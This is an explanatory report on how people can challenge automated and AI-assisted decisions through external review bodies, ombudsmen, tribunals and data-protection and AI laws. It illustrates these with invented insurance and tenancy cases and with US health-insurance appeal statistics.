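# Independent External Review of Individual AI Decisions: Review Organisations, Ombudsmen and Tribunals

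## How independent external review works

Independent external review is a fresh decision on one person's case by a body outside the organisation that made the first decision. It exists wherever large organisations decide what people may have, such as when a health insurer refuses to pay for an operation, a government office stops a benefit, or a social media company closes an account. Software is now used in many of these decisions. A decision is automated if a computer system makes it alone or if the system's output strongly influences a human decision-maker. Most of the bodies that review automated decisions are older than the software, and lawmakers designed them with human decision-makers in mind. The main exception is a set of dispute settlement bodies for online platforms, which the European Union provided for in its Digital Services Act of 2022.

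### One refused claim, step by step

In an invented case, Peter Lund breaks a hip and spends twelve days in a rehabilitation hospital, which bills his health plan. The plan's software compares the claim with earlier ones and estimates a 0.31 probability that all twelve days were medically necessary. Claims below 0.50 go to a doctor on the plan's staff. The doctor spends a minute or two on Lund's claim, agrees with the estimate and denies payment for the last seven days, which leaves Lund owing 10,500 dollars.

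The next steps depend on the country and the kind of dispute. For American health insurance, *Internal claims and appeals and external review processes* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets nearly every step.

According to *Internal Claims and Appeals* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and helps oversee private coverage, a plan has 30 calendar days to rule on care already received and 15 to rule on care requested in advance. A denial notice must identify the claim, give the denial code and its meaning, describe any standard the plan applied and explain how to appeal. Nothing on the federal list requires the plan to mention the score. Lund learns that the plan judged seven of his days not medically necessary.

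**Internal review** is a second look by the organisation that made the decision. Lund may read his claim file and send in evidence, and the plan must show him any new evidence or reasoning early enough for him to answer it. The plan may not hire, pay or promote its reviewers based on how likely they are to back a denial. If the plan breaks these rules in more than a trivial way, Lund can go straight to the outside body. In this example, the plan follows the rules, and a second staff doctor upholds the refusal.

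Lund has four months from receiving that notice to ask for external review. Under the federal procedure, his request goes to the plan, which has five business days to check that he had coverage at the time, that he finished the internal appeal and that his forms are complete. Retroactive cancellations of coverage qualify for external review, as do denials that involve medical judgment, but disputes over whether someone was eligible to join the plan do not.

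An automated refusal can involve medical judgment even when it seems only to apply a numerical limit. In one example from the federal rule, a plan covers 30 physical therapy visits and will cover more if a treatment plan shows medical need. A patient asks for a 31st visit and receives a refusal that mentions only the limit. A computer could issue this refusal by counting visits, but the refusal still involves medical judgment because the plan allows further visits on medical grounds. The patient may therefore take it to external review.

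**Transfer of the file.** Lund's case goes to an independent review organisation (IRO), a private body that decides disputes over health insurance denials, usually with clinicians as reviewers. Once an IRO has the case, the plan has five business days to hand over the documents and information it considered. Read literally, this rule covers the 0.31 if the doctor relied on it, though the rule does not mention software. If the file comes late, the IRO may end the review and reverse the denial. A ruling for the complainant because the other side did not supply the material is called a default decision, and it is not a finding on whether the treatment was necessary.

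Lund has ten business days to add material, and he sends his physiotherapist's notes. The IRO must forward them to the plan, which can still reverse its decision and pay, ending the review.

The IRO's doctor reads the whole file and does not have to defer to the plan's two refusals. The file includes the medical records, the treating doctor's recommendation, practice guidelines, the terms of the plan and the plan's own clinical criteria. The IRO must issue a written ruling with reasons within 45 days, or within 72 hours if delay would seriously endanger the patient. Suppose the doctor concludes from the physiotherapist's notes that Lund could not safely climb stairs until the twelfth day, and reverses the denial.

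**Enforcement.** The plan must pay immediately. Either side may still be able to go to court, but under the minimum standards for state procedures an insurer cannot withhold payment while it waits for a court ruling. The reviewer's decision settles Lund's claim, but the federal rule does not require the plan to change the software's threshold or reopen other claims that scored 0.31. Doing so would be a systemic remedy, a correction to the rule, model or process behind many decisions.

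*This Little-Known Appeal Could Force Your Insurer to Pay for Lifesaving Care* (Eldeib, 2025) describes how Teressa Sutton-Schulman requested an external appeal after a denial of her husband's treatment, which had cost the couple more than $70,000. The case went to an outside doctor, Neal Goldenberg, who helped overturn the denial.

### The four kinds of body

American IROs work under two arrangements. In states whose own procedures meet the federal minimum, the state or another neutral party assigns the IRO, at random or in rotation, and the insurer pays. Elsewhere, a plan may itself contract with at least three IROs and spread cases among them. Under the state standards, an IRO may not belong to an insurer or to a trade association of insurers or health care providers, and neither the IRO nor its reviewer may have a material tie to the patient, the treating doctor or the maker of the drug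 in dispute. According to the page *External Review* on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance website, insurers must by law accept the result and a patient pays at most 25 dollars.

An ombudsman is an office that investigates complaints against public bodies or firms and recommends or orders a remedy. The office asks the questions and collects the documents, so the complainant does not have to argue a case as in court. Ombudsmen's powers vary widely. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks and insurers, decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, and its final decision binds the firm if the complainant accepts it. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which covers UK government departments and the health service in England, looks for poor administration and can only recommend a remedy.

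A tribunal is a specialist judicial body that hears appeals, usually against government decisions. When Britain's welfare department refuses a disability benefit, the claimant asks the department to reconsider and may then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge normally sits with a doctor and a member who has experience of disability. The tribunal can hear the claimant in person and replace the department's decision with its own. The department must carry out the new decision unless it successfully appeals.

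The newest kind is the dispute settlement body, which a national regulator certifies under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act to review platforms' decisions about content and accounts. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine, among them Appeals Centre Europe, certified in Ireland, and User Rights, certified in Germany. The user can choose any of the nine that covers the platform and the language. Certification lasts up to five years and requires a body to be independent and expert, and to pay its reviewers the same whatever the outcome. The user need not try the platform's own complaint system first, as the Czech Telecommunication Office explains in *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, and a user who loses does not owe the platform its costs. Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission, in *Out-of-court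 dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act*, adds that the bodies guarantee human review. Their weakness is that a platform must engage in good faith but can reject the ruling.

| Body | Who sits | What it may examine | Does the ruling bind? | Cost to the complainant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRO (United States) | A clinician, with legal experts where needed | The medical judgment, afresh, within the terms of the plan | Yes, subject to the courts | None, or up to $25 |
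| Ombudsman (UK examples) | An investigator, and an ombudsman for the final decision | Fairness or quality of administration | The financial ombudsman's does, if the complainant accepts; the parliamentary ombudsman only recommends | None |
| Tribunal (UK benefits) | A judge, often with a doctor or other specialist | Facts and law, afresh | Yes, subject to further appeal | None |
| Dispute settlement body (EU) | Reviewers with expertise in platform rules or illegal content | The platform's decision, against its terms or the law | No | Usually none or a small fee |

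These bodies differ as much in who appoints and pays them as in their powers. These arrangements affect the risk of capture, in which a review body drifts towards the interests of those who appoint it, pay it or bring it cases.

### Procedures that resemble external review

When a firm promises "human review" of an automated decision, it usually means internal review. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, includes a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) notes that guidance on this right points to review by the organisation that made the decision. An internal reviewer may be careful and fair, but still works for that organisation.

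A regulator that receives a complaint normally considers whether the firm broke the rules, and it may fine the firm without doing anything for the person who complained. Maryland is a borderline case, because its insurance regulator rules on the individual dispute. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Health Care Appeals and Grievance Law 2024 Report*, a patient who is unhappy with the ruling may ask for a hearing, whereas the insurer can only petition a court. For the patient, this is effectively external review by a government office instead of an IRO.

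A system audit examines the model or process and does not change individual outcomes. In Texas, for instance, the insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system for reviewing care at any time, as KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Even if an auditor found that the 0.50 threshold in Lund's plan was too strict for thousands of hip patients, Lund would still owe the money.

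Lawsuits can have wider effects than any of these, but few people would spend the time and money to bring one over a single claim. KFF describes class actions in which patients argue that insurers used particular algorithms to deny claims without assessing each patient; those cases were still in court in May 2026. In a separate case, the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk. That case ended in a settlement with a fund for the people affected, a larger remedy than any IRO can order.

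### Deciding afresh and checking legality

Lund's reviewer asked whether he needed the last seven days in hospital. Lawyers call this *de novo* ("from the beginning") review, or merits review. A judge who checks only legality would ask whether the plan followed its own procedure, considered what it had to consider, and reached a conclusion that the rules allowed. A refusal can pass that test even if most rehabilitation doctors would think it mistaken, and it can fail even if the outcome was right, for example because the plan never let Lund see his file.

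A reviewer who decides afresh replaces the old decision with a new one, while a court that finds a decision unlawful commonly sends the case back, and the organisation may then lawfully reach the same result again. Many systems use both kinds of review in sequence. In Britain, the First-tier Tribunal decides benefit appeals afresh, and an appeal from there to the Upper Tribunal must be based on an error of law. Ombudsmen who look for poor administration fall somewhere between the two, since they can criticise delay or a careless explanation without saying what the decision should have been.

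Even when it decides a case afresh, an IRO must respect the terms of the plan unless they conflict with the law. If Lund's plan had excluded rehabilitation hospitals, the reviewer could not have awarded him the stay even if he needed it. A fresh decision may also rest on evidence that the first decision-maker never saw. Lund won because of the physiotherapist's notes, which the plan's doctor did not have. The overturn rate, the share of decided appeals that end in reversal, therefore counts both bad first decisions and decisions made on incomplete evidence. This makes it a poor estimate of the error rate, the share of all adverse decisions that were wrong.

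When an AI model contributed to a decision, the two kinds of review differ in how much the reviewer needs to know about it. The IRO's doctor can decide Lund's claim without knowing that a model exists. This is a great practical advantage for patients, who can win without obtaining or understanding the model, but it also means that a reversal does not show why the plan refused. A legality check is more likely to require examining the model, because a judge cannot tell whether the plan considered Lund's circumstances without knowing what the software took into account and how far the plan's doctor relied on it.

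### Why an "AI decision" is hard to identify

A doctor signed the refusal of Lund's claim, as the law requires in many places. In Maryland, only a physician, or a panel that includes one, may issue a denial, and since 2025 state law has provided that software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care, according to *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials* by Mary Kwei, an official at the state's insurance regulator. Every medical denial there is therefore formally a person's decision, but the signature does not show how much the AI's score influenced the doctor. Lund's doctor might have read the file and formed an independent view, or might have clicked through a queue that the software had already sorted.

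Models can also shape denials without recommending any. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists automatic approval of clearly approvable requests among the technology's potential benefits. If a model approves the easy cases and passes on the rest, humans make every denial, but the model has chosen whose claims they scrutinise. Not all automation is AI, however. Insurers used fixed decision trees long before machine learning, and KFF points out that the bulk denials in the Labor Department's case did not necessarily involve AI. Still, in a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, cited by KFF, 84% used AI or machine learning for some task, ranging from disease management programmes to prior authorisation.

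Review bodies seldom record any of this. Federal rules list what an IRO must put in its ruling, including the claim, the reason for the denial, the evidence and the IRO's own reasoning, but they don't require it to mention software. California's Department of Managed Health Care publishes one of the fullest public records of external review, *Independent Medical Review (IMR) Determinations, Trend*, which contains every such decision since January 2001. A copy of the file, the *California Independent Medical Review Dataset*, has eleven fields, among them diagnosis, treatment, age range, gender and whether the reviewer upheld or overturned the denial. It has no field for whether software took part, so unless the free-text summary of findings mentions it, a claim like Lund's would look the same as one that a doctor had refused unaided.

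The outcome of a review does not show what caused the denial. In its report on a study of overturned denials in New York, the trade news site Healthcare Dive lists human error, outdated clinical criteria and improper conduct by insurers as possible reasons for a denial. Any of these could occur with or without an AI model in the process. *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, from Stanford Health Policy, reports that no public data show whether insurers' use of AI leads to better or worse outcomes.

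Since October 2025, Maryland has required insurers to state in their quarterly reports whether they used "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in making adverse decisions, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (2025). This category is wide enough to include a machine-learning model that predicts length of stay and, on a literal reading, a simple program that checks dates. Insurers must report software use for denials but not for later appeals, so the form alone will not show whether patients who challenge software-assisted denials win more often than others.

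## What current law gives a person who challenges an AI decision

Peter Lund got his outside doctor without having to show that software had scored his claim. Under laws on automated decisions and personal data, by contrast, a person's rights usually depend on how much of the decision a machine made. Those rights are mostly to an explanation, a correction of wrong data or a second look by the organisation that made the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, California's privacy regulations and Colorado's new statute, SB 26-189, all follow this pattern, and none of them entitles a person to a fresh decision from an outside body.

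### European and British data law

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously, such as the instant refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person may put their side, contest the decision and obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, so the bank that refused the loan also provides the human reviewer. The applicant can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court. The authority can order the bank to provide the review it owed, but it does not decide whether the applicant should get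 the loan.

The word "solely" excludes many people. If Lund lived in Germany, his insurer would argue that a doctor had refused his claim. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Lund could argue the same about his score of 0.31, but he would need evidence of how far the doctor relied on it, and the insurer holds that evidence.

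The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it decided alone. One of the paper's examples is a tool that Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the grade. The paper offers practical advice, not legal interpretation, so a claimant cannot enforce it.

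In the UK, the 2025 Act replaced Article 22 with new provisions, including Article 22C, which has applied since 5 February 2026. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that a person subject to a significant, solely automated decision must be able to get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the result. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22C by having an official rubber-stamp the AI's output, but if the official gives the case real attention, the person has no right under Article 22C to contest the decision.

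People in that position can still challenge a public authority in court. Huq argues that they should use the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 dispute, which requires a public decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for the decision. On this argument, an official who relies on an AI recommendation should also check whether the system is suitable and reliable. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. Paul Craig, an administrative law scholar whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests stricter review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, since information about the system may become central to a rational decision. A claimant who won on this ground would normally get only a new decision from the same authority.

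### The EU AI Act after the delay

Two articles of the AI Act give rights to people outside the companies that build and use AI. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the national regulator that enforces the rules on AI products. The regulator takes complaints into account in its supervision but does not reopen the complainant's case.

Article 86 is closer to what a refused claimant wants. It applies to decisions based on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, the affected person has a right to obtain from the organisation a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give a right to a new decision.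 It also may not cover a case like Lund's, because Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but does not mention private insurers' decisions on claims.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 8 July and delayed most of its high-risk rules. It came into force on 27 July, less than a week before those rules were due to apply, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

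The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but under the amended *Article 113* the Act in general has applied since 2 August 2026. Articles 85 and 86 are in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading both already apply. Someone using Article 86 today could still face two problems. The rule that classifies a system as high-risk is postponed, so a bank might reply that it does not yet have a high-risk system to explain. The duty on developers to give users proper instructions is also postponed, and the bank needs those instructions to write the explanation. A court might reject the bank's reply, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Until a court rules, a claimant would be unwise to count on the right before December 2027.

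### Colorado and California

Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and is broader than Article 22, because it covers software that "materially influences" a decision even if a person makes it.

Suppose Joan Pruitt applies to rent a flat in Denver. The letting company's screening program gives her 52 out of 100, and the company rejects her because it requires at least 60. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the company to tell applicants beforehand that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of the rejection, the company must describe in plain language the program's part in the decision and explain her rights. She can then ask for the program's name and developer and the types and sources of data it used.

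Pruitt discovers that the program counted the eviction of another tenant with the same name. She can have the eviction record corrected, but she cannot insist that the score be corrected, because the correction right excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". To change the outcome she needs the Act's "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained in such reviews, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output and avoid defaulting to that output. But the company chooses the reviewer, and the definition does not bar it from choosing the manager who rejected her. The Act also sets no deadline for the review and does not require the company to keep the flat vacant in the meantime.

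The company owes Pruitt a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the Act does not define. The attorney general must issue rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, and those rules may narrow the phrase. Without them, a company that rejects 200,000 applicants a year could argue that individual reviews cost too much, so the right could be weakest at the firms that automate the most decisions.

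If the company refuses, Pruitt cannot sue under this Act, though she keeps any claim she has under other laws, such as those against discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and must usually give the company 60 days to cure a breach that looks curable. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general must report to legislators in January 2028 and January 2029 on the number of cases brought and cure periods offered. The reports need not include how many people asked for human review or how many decisions changed, so Colorado will not produce an overturn rate even for internal review.

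SB 26-189 replaced a broader 2024 law before that law took effect. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the provisions that were dropped, including a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and mandatory impact assessments. Neither law provides for an outside reviewer. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, which originally challenged the 2024 law, could delay the new one.

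Colorado's SB 26-189 has important exemptions. Its human review provisions apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health plans, only in employment decisions. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying with it in their insurance business. Content moderation and fraud prevention fall outside its definition of a consequential decision. If Lund lived in Denver, the law would give him no review of his hospital claim.

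California's regulations on automated decision-making technology start on the same day. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) compares them with Colorado's law. Californians can opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and lending, unless the business chooses to offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. The regulations cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, and they leave out insurance and public benefits, which Colorado includes in principle.

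| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Who responds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly serious effects | Human intervention, a hearing for their side, a chance to contest | The organisation that decided | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Any suspected breach of the Act | An investigation, at the regulator's discretion | National regulator | 2 August 2026 |
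| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a high-risk system in Annex III | An explanation | The organisation that decided | 2 August 2026, but uncertain before December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant, without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention, a chance to contest | The organisation that decided | 5 February 2026 |
| California regulations | Technology substantially replaces human decision-making | An opt-out, or a human appeal if the business prefers | The business that decided | 1 January 2027 |
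| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software materially influences the outcome | Explanation, data correction, human review where commercially reasonable | The organisation that decided | 1 January 2027 |

### Where outside review does exist

Rules for particular sectors fill some of the gap. People can go to an outside body to challenge medical denials in the US, benefit refusals in Britain and, under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms' decisions. They can also take complaints about British banks and insurers to one. They do not have to prove that software took part, so they avoid the argument about "solely" and "materially" that can defeat a case under the general laws.

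The same rules leave out people like Pruitt. No outside body in Colorado will decide afresh whether she should have the flat, or whether a rejected applicant should have a job. A likely reason is that sector review developed around entitlements. A health plan promises to pay for necessary care, and a statute sets out who qualifies for a disability benefit, so an outsider can check a refusal against the promise or the statute. An employer does not owe a job to any particular applicant. A reviewer could establish that the software used someone else's eviction record, but would then have to choose between Pruitt and the tenant who got the flat.

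People affected by government decisions can also have no right of appeal. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords in December 2024 that an algorithm at Britain's welfare department had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error (Parallel Parliament, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, 2024). The example came from the campaign group Big Brother Watch. A claimant who loses the benefit can appeal to a tribunal, but one who is investigated needlessly and keeps the benefit has no entitlement decision to appeal.

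### The bill that would have required outside review

Clement-Jones's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, proposed in the UK Parliament, would have covered government software as a whole. Clause 9 would have required the Secretary of State to ensure that people could challenge a decision, or obtain redress for it, through "an independent dispute resolution service". The clause also covered a "class of decisions", so one challenge could have concerned everyone affected by a faulty rule. This is closer to a systemic remedy than anything an American review organisation can order.

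Clause 9 left open who would appoint or pay the service, whether its rulings would bind and how quickly it must act. The bill covered tools that "inform, recommend or make" decisions, but clause 9 referred to decisions "made by" a system, so a department could have argued that an official who accepted a recommendation had made the decision. The bill also excluded national security, software that merely carries out a well-understood calculation, and any system that an authority acquired before the law was six months old. Other clauses would have helped a reviewer by requiring authorities to keep logs, for five years in most cases, that recorded whether each final decision followed the system's recommendation. Lund lacks this kind of evidence about his insurer's doctor.

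The government declined to support the bill. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister who replied to the December debate, said new legislation on transparency and impact assessments was unnecessary for now because departments already had to publish records of their algorithmic tools under a mandatory transparency standard. On redress, she relied on data protection law, according to Parallel Parliament's extract of her speech. She said people subject to solely automated decisions already had the right to human intervention and to challenge the outcome, and could complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which can impose large penalties. She concluded that data protection law "broadly covered" the bill's proposals.

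That answer is sound on transparency but doesn't deal well with clause 9. The Commissioner examines whether an organisation handled personal data lawfully, so a complaint would do little for someone whose data the department handled correctly but whose claim it wrongly refused. The safeguards that Jones cited also cover only solely automated decisions, while the bill's general scope included tools that advise officials. A better objection would have been that many people already have a tribunal, which a new service might duplicate. Parallel Parliament's transcript of the third reading (2025) shows that the Conservative opposition had other worries, chiefly the broad definition of algorithmic systems and the duty to reassess tools that may change daily.

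The Lords passed the bill on 7 February 2025 and sent it to the Commons. Westminster Brief, a site that tracks legislation, lists no activity after that date. The UK Parliament's page on the bill places it in the 2024–26 session, which has ended. It was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual legislator rather than the government, and such bills lapse if they are unfinished when the session ends.

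### Newer proposals

In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, made up of members of both Houses, found that gaps between existing laws would leave some people harmed by AI without redress. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations in the report, including due diligence duties for AI developers. The government's reply was due by mid-November. A regulator could make systems safer, but unless Parliament also gave it power over individual disputes, a person whose claim was refused would still have to challenge the decision elsewhere.

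The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has taken up the public sector's use of automated decisions. Its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) describes a coherent legal framework for these decisions as arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law", and considers judicial review poorly suited to scrutinising them. The project will start by identifying significant government systems and the legal barriers they face. It may lead to an overarching framework, reforms for particular departments or only a guide to good practice, and the programme does not commit the Commission to any form of external review. New Zealand is at a similar stage. Its justice minister asked for a review of government automation in April 2026, and the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) reports that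 the country has no overarching law on the subject.

The Law Commission has a separate project on internal review in government. The project may affect more people than clause 9 would have, because internal reviewers decide far more benefit, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do. The Commission wants to find principles that produce correct decisions the first time, reduce successful appeals and pass lessons from appeals back to the officials who make the original decisions. It also expects those principles to allow for growing automation.

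## Appeal records in health insurance

The largest public record of appeal outcomes comes from American health insurance, and it includes two rates that are easy to confuse. The internal overturn rate is the share of appeals in which an insurer reverses its own denial, and the external overturn rate is the share in which an outside reviewer reverses the insurer. News reports often describe both as denials "overturned on appeal". For example, one Healthcare Dive article reported New York's external rate of almost 53% alongside an internal rate of more than 80% for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare.

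### External review in New York and three other states

In a research letter published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in April 2026, Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues studied New York because its public data include the insurer's name in each case. According to *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* (2026), a news article reprinted by the state's mental health association (MHANYS), New York's three certified IROs closed 51,394 cases between 31 May 2019 and 10 December 2025 and overturned 46.7% of the denials, wholly or partly.

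The share of denials that reviewers overturned varied widely by type of care. They overturned 78.4% of 6,469 home health care denials, about 61% of denials for mental health or addiction treatment, and 45.1% of cancer denials. The rate varied less by the insurer's stated reason, at 47.1% for denials based on medical necessity, 44% for treatments the insurer called experimental, and 42.9% for drugs outside the plan's approved list. Home health care accounted for about a fifth of all reversals, and without it the overall rate would have been about 42%.

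Differences in the kind of care also complicate comparisons between insurers. The external overturn rate ran from about 36% for MetroPlus to 85% for Centers Plan for Healthy Living, with Aetna, Anthem and most other large insurers between 40% and just over 50%. Centers Plan specialises in long-term care for older and disabled people, much of it at home. People's Action Institute (2025), a campaign group that analysed New York's data, put the rate for managed long-term care plans as a whole at 72%. Centers Plan's rate is still higher than that, but the gap is much smaller than its gap with Aetna.

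The overturn rate in New York rose from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025, while the number of cases went from 4,128 to 9,805. These counts overstate the growth in cases because the 2019 data start on 31 May. At the same daily pace, a full year would have produced about 7,000 cases. The rise in the overturn rate is harder to dismiss, but it has several possible causes. Insurers may have refused more care that they should have covered. Doctors may have become better at choosing and documenting cases. Home care may also have made up a growing share of cases, which would raise the overall rate even if reviewers treated every kind of claim as before. Ayesha Rahim, a co-author of the study, said that without a comparison group the team could not tell such explanations apart. In their letter, the researchers nevertheless took rising volumes and rates as a sign that "upstream oversight may not be functioning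 as intended", according to Healthcare Dive. The figures give a regulator reasonable grounds to investigate, but they don't establish what, if anything, insurers did wrong.

Grace Lin of the University of California, San Francisco and colleagues pooled external reviews from California, New York, Washington and Oregon for 2019 to 2023. *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*, a trade-press summary in Becker's, gives a total of 51,236 cases, of which reviewers overturned 46%. New York contributed 33,259 of the cases (65%), and Bruch's study also covers New York in those years. The two studies therefore largely count the same decisions, so Bruch's similar figure of 46.7% is weaker support than it would be if it came from separate data.

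Reviewers overturned most denials in California but upheld more than two-thirds in Washington. Insurers in Washington may make better decisions, patients there may appeal weaker cases, or the reviewers may be stricter, and outcome counts alone can't show which. Lin's team studied genetic tests for cancer, a narrower category in which the cases should be more alike. UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* counts 941 cases, with nearly a third of the denials overturned. The rate still ranged from 7.3% for melanoma tests to 54.8% for ovarian cancer tests. The researchers suggested that a high rate may mean an insurer's policy has fallen behind the clinical evidence. If so, the insurer's own reviewers could apply the policy faithfully and still have half their denials overturned, and the remedy would be to rewrite the policy.

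### Denials that insurers reverse themselves

Medicare pays Medicare Advantage insurers a fixed monthly amount for each member, so they can save money by refusing care. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined how these insurers handled June 2024 requests for admission to three kinds of facility after a hospital stay. The data cover 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

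HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers overturned their own decisions in 95% of the appeals. No outside reviewer took part in these reversals.

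Half of all the requests went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose prediction software is the subject of a lawsuit by patients. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. Its volume and denial rate imply that it issued nearly 60% of all the denials, so if patients appealed at similar rates everywhere, insurers must also have reversed about 92% of the other nursing facility denials that patients appealed. The inspector general's figures do not separate decisions that software influenced from those it did not.

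For the two more expensive kinds of facility, the insurers gave way much less often. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* puts the reversal rate on appeal at 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions. The appeal rates were higher too, at 31% and 36%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). Applied to 1,000 denials of each kind, these percentages give:

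| Of every 1,000 denials | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 820 | 690 | 640 |
| The insurer reversed itself | 171 | 133 | 130 |
| The insurer upheld the denial | 9 | 177 | 230 |

Cost may explain part of the contrast. KFF cites average Medicare payments of $16,000 for a nursing facility stay, $24,000 for rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital, so reversing a denial of nursing care costs an insurer least. Medicare also sets demanding conditions for the two costlier settings, so more of those denials may have been correct. But reversal rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, and Medicare's rules cannot explain that difference because they are the same for all insurers.

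The inspector general concluded that some patients were initially refused care they needed, and was also concerned about denials that nobody appealed. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that the reports ignored context such as missing documents. Missing documents can explain a reversal, for example when a hospital forgets to attach a therapist's assessment and then sends it with the appeal. They are a less convincing explanation for UnitedHealth's record, because it reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials. If paperwork was the reason nearly every time, a phone call to the hospital before the refusal would have avoided the appeal. KFF reports that the initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average across the three kinds of facility, and many Medicare Advantage members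 pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

KFF offers another explanation. If few patients appeal, an insurer can deny care freely and concede whenever someone objects, because a case that reaches the outside reviewer might hurt the insurer's "star rating", the quality score on which Medicare bases bonus payments. On this account, 95% reflects insurers' decisions about which cases are worth defending as much as their judgments about who needed care. This incentive is about to shrink. Reed Smith's *CMS Makes Structural Changes to Star Ratings System for Medicare Advantage* lists "Reviewing Appeals Decisions", the measure that scores insurers on the outside reviewer's rulings, among those that CMS will drop from the 2029 ratings, which would have used appeals from 2027. If insurers have been conceding to protect their scores, they should start to uphold more denials in January 2027,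 and the outside reviewer should receive more cases.

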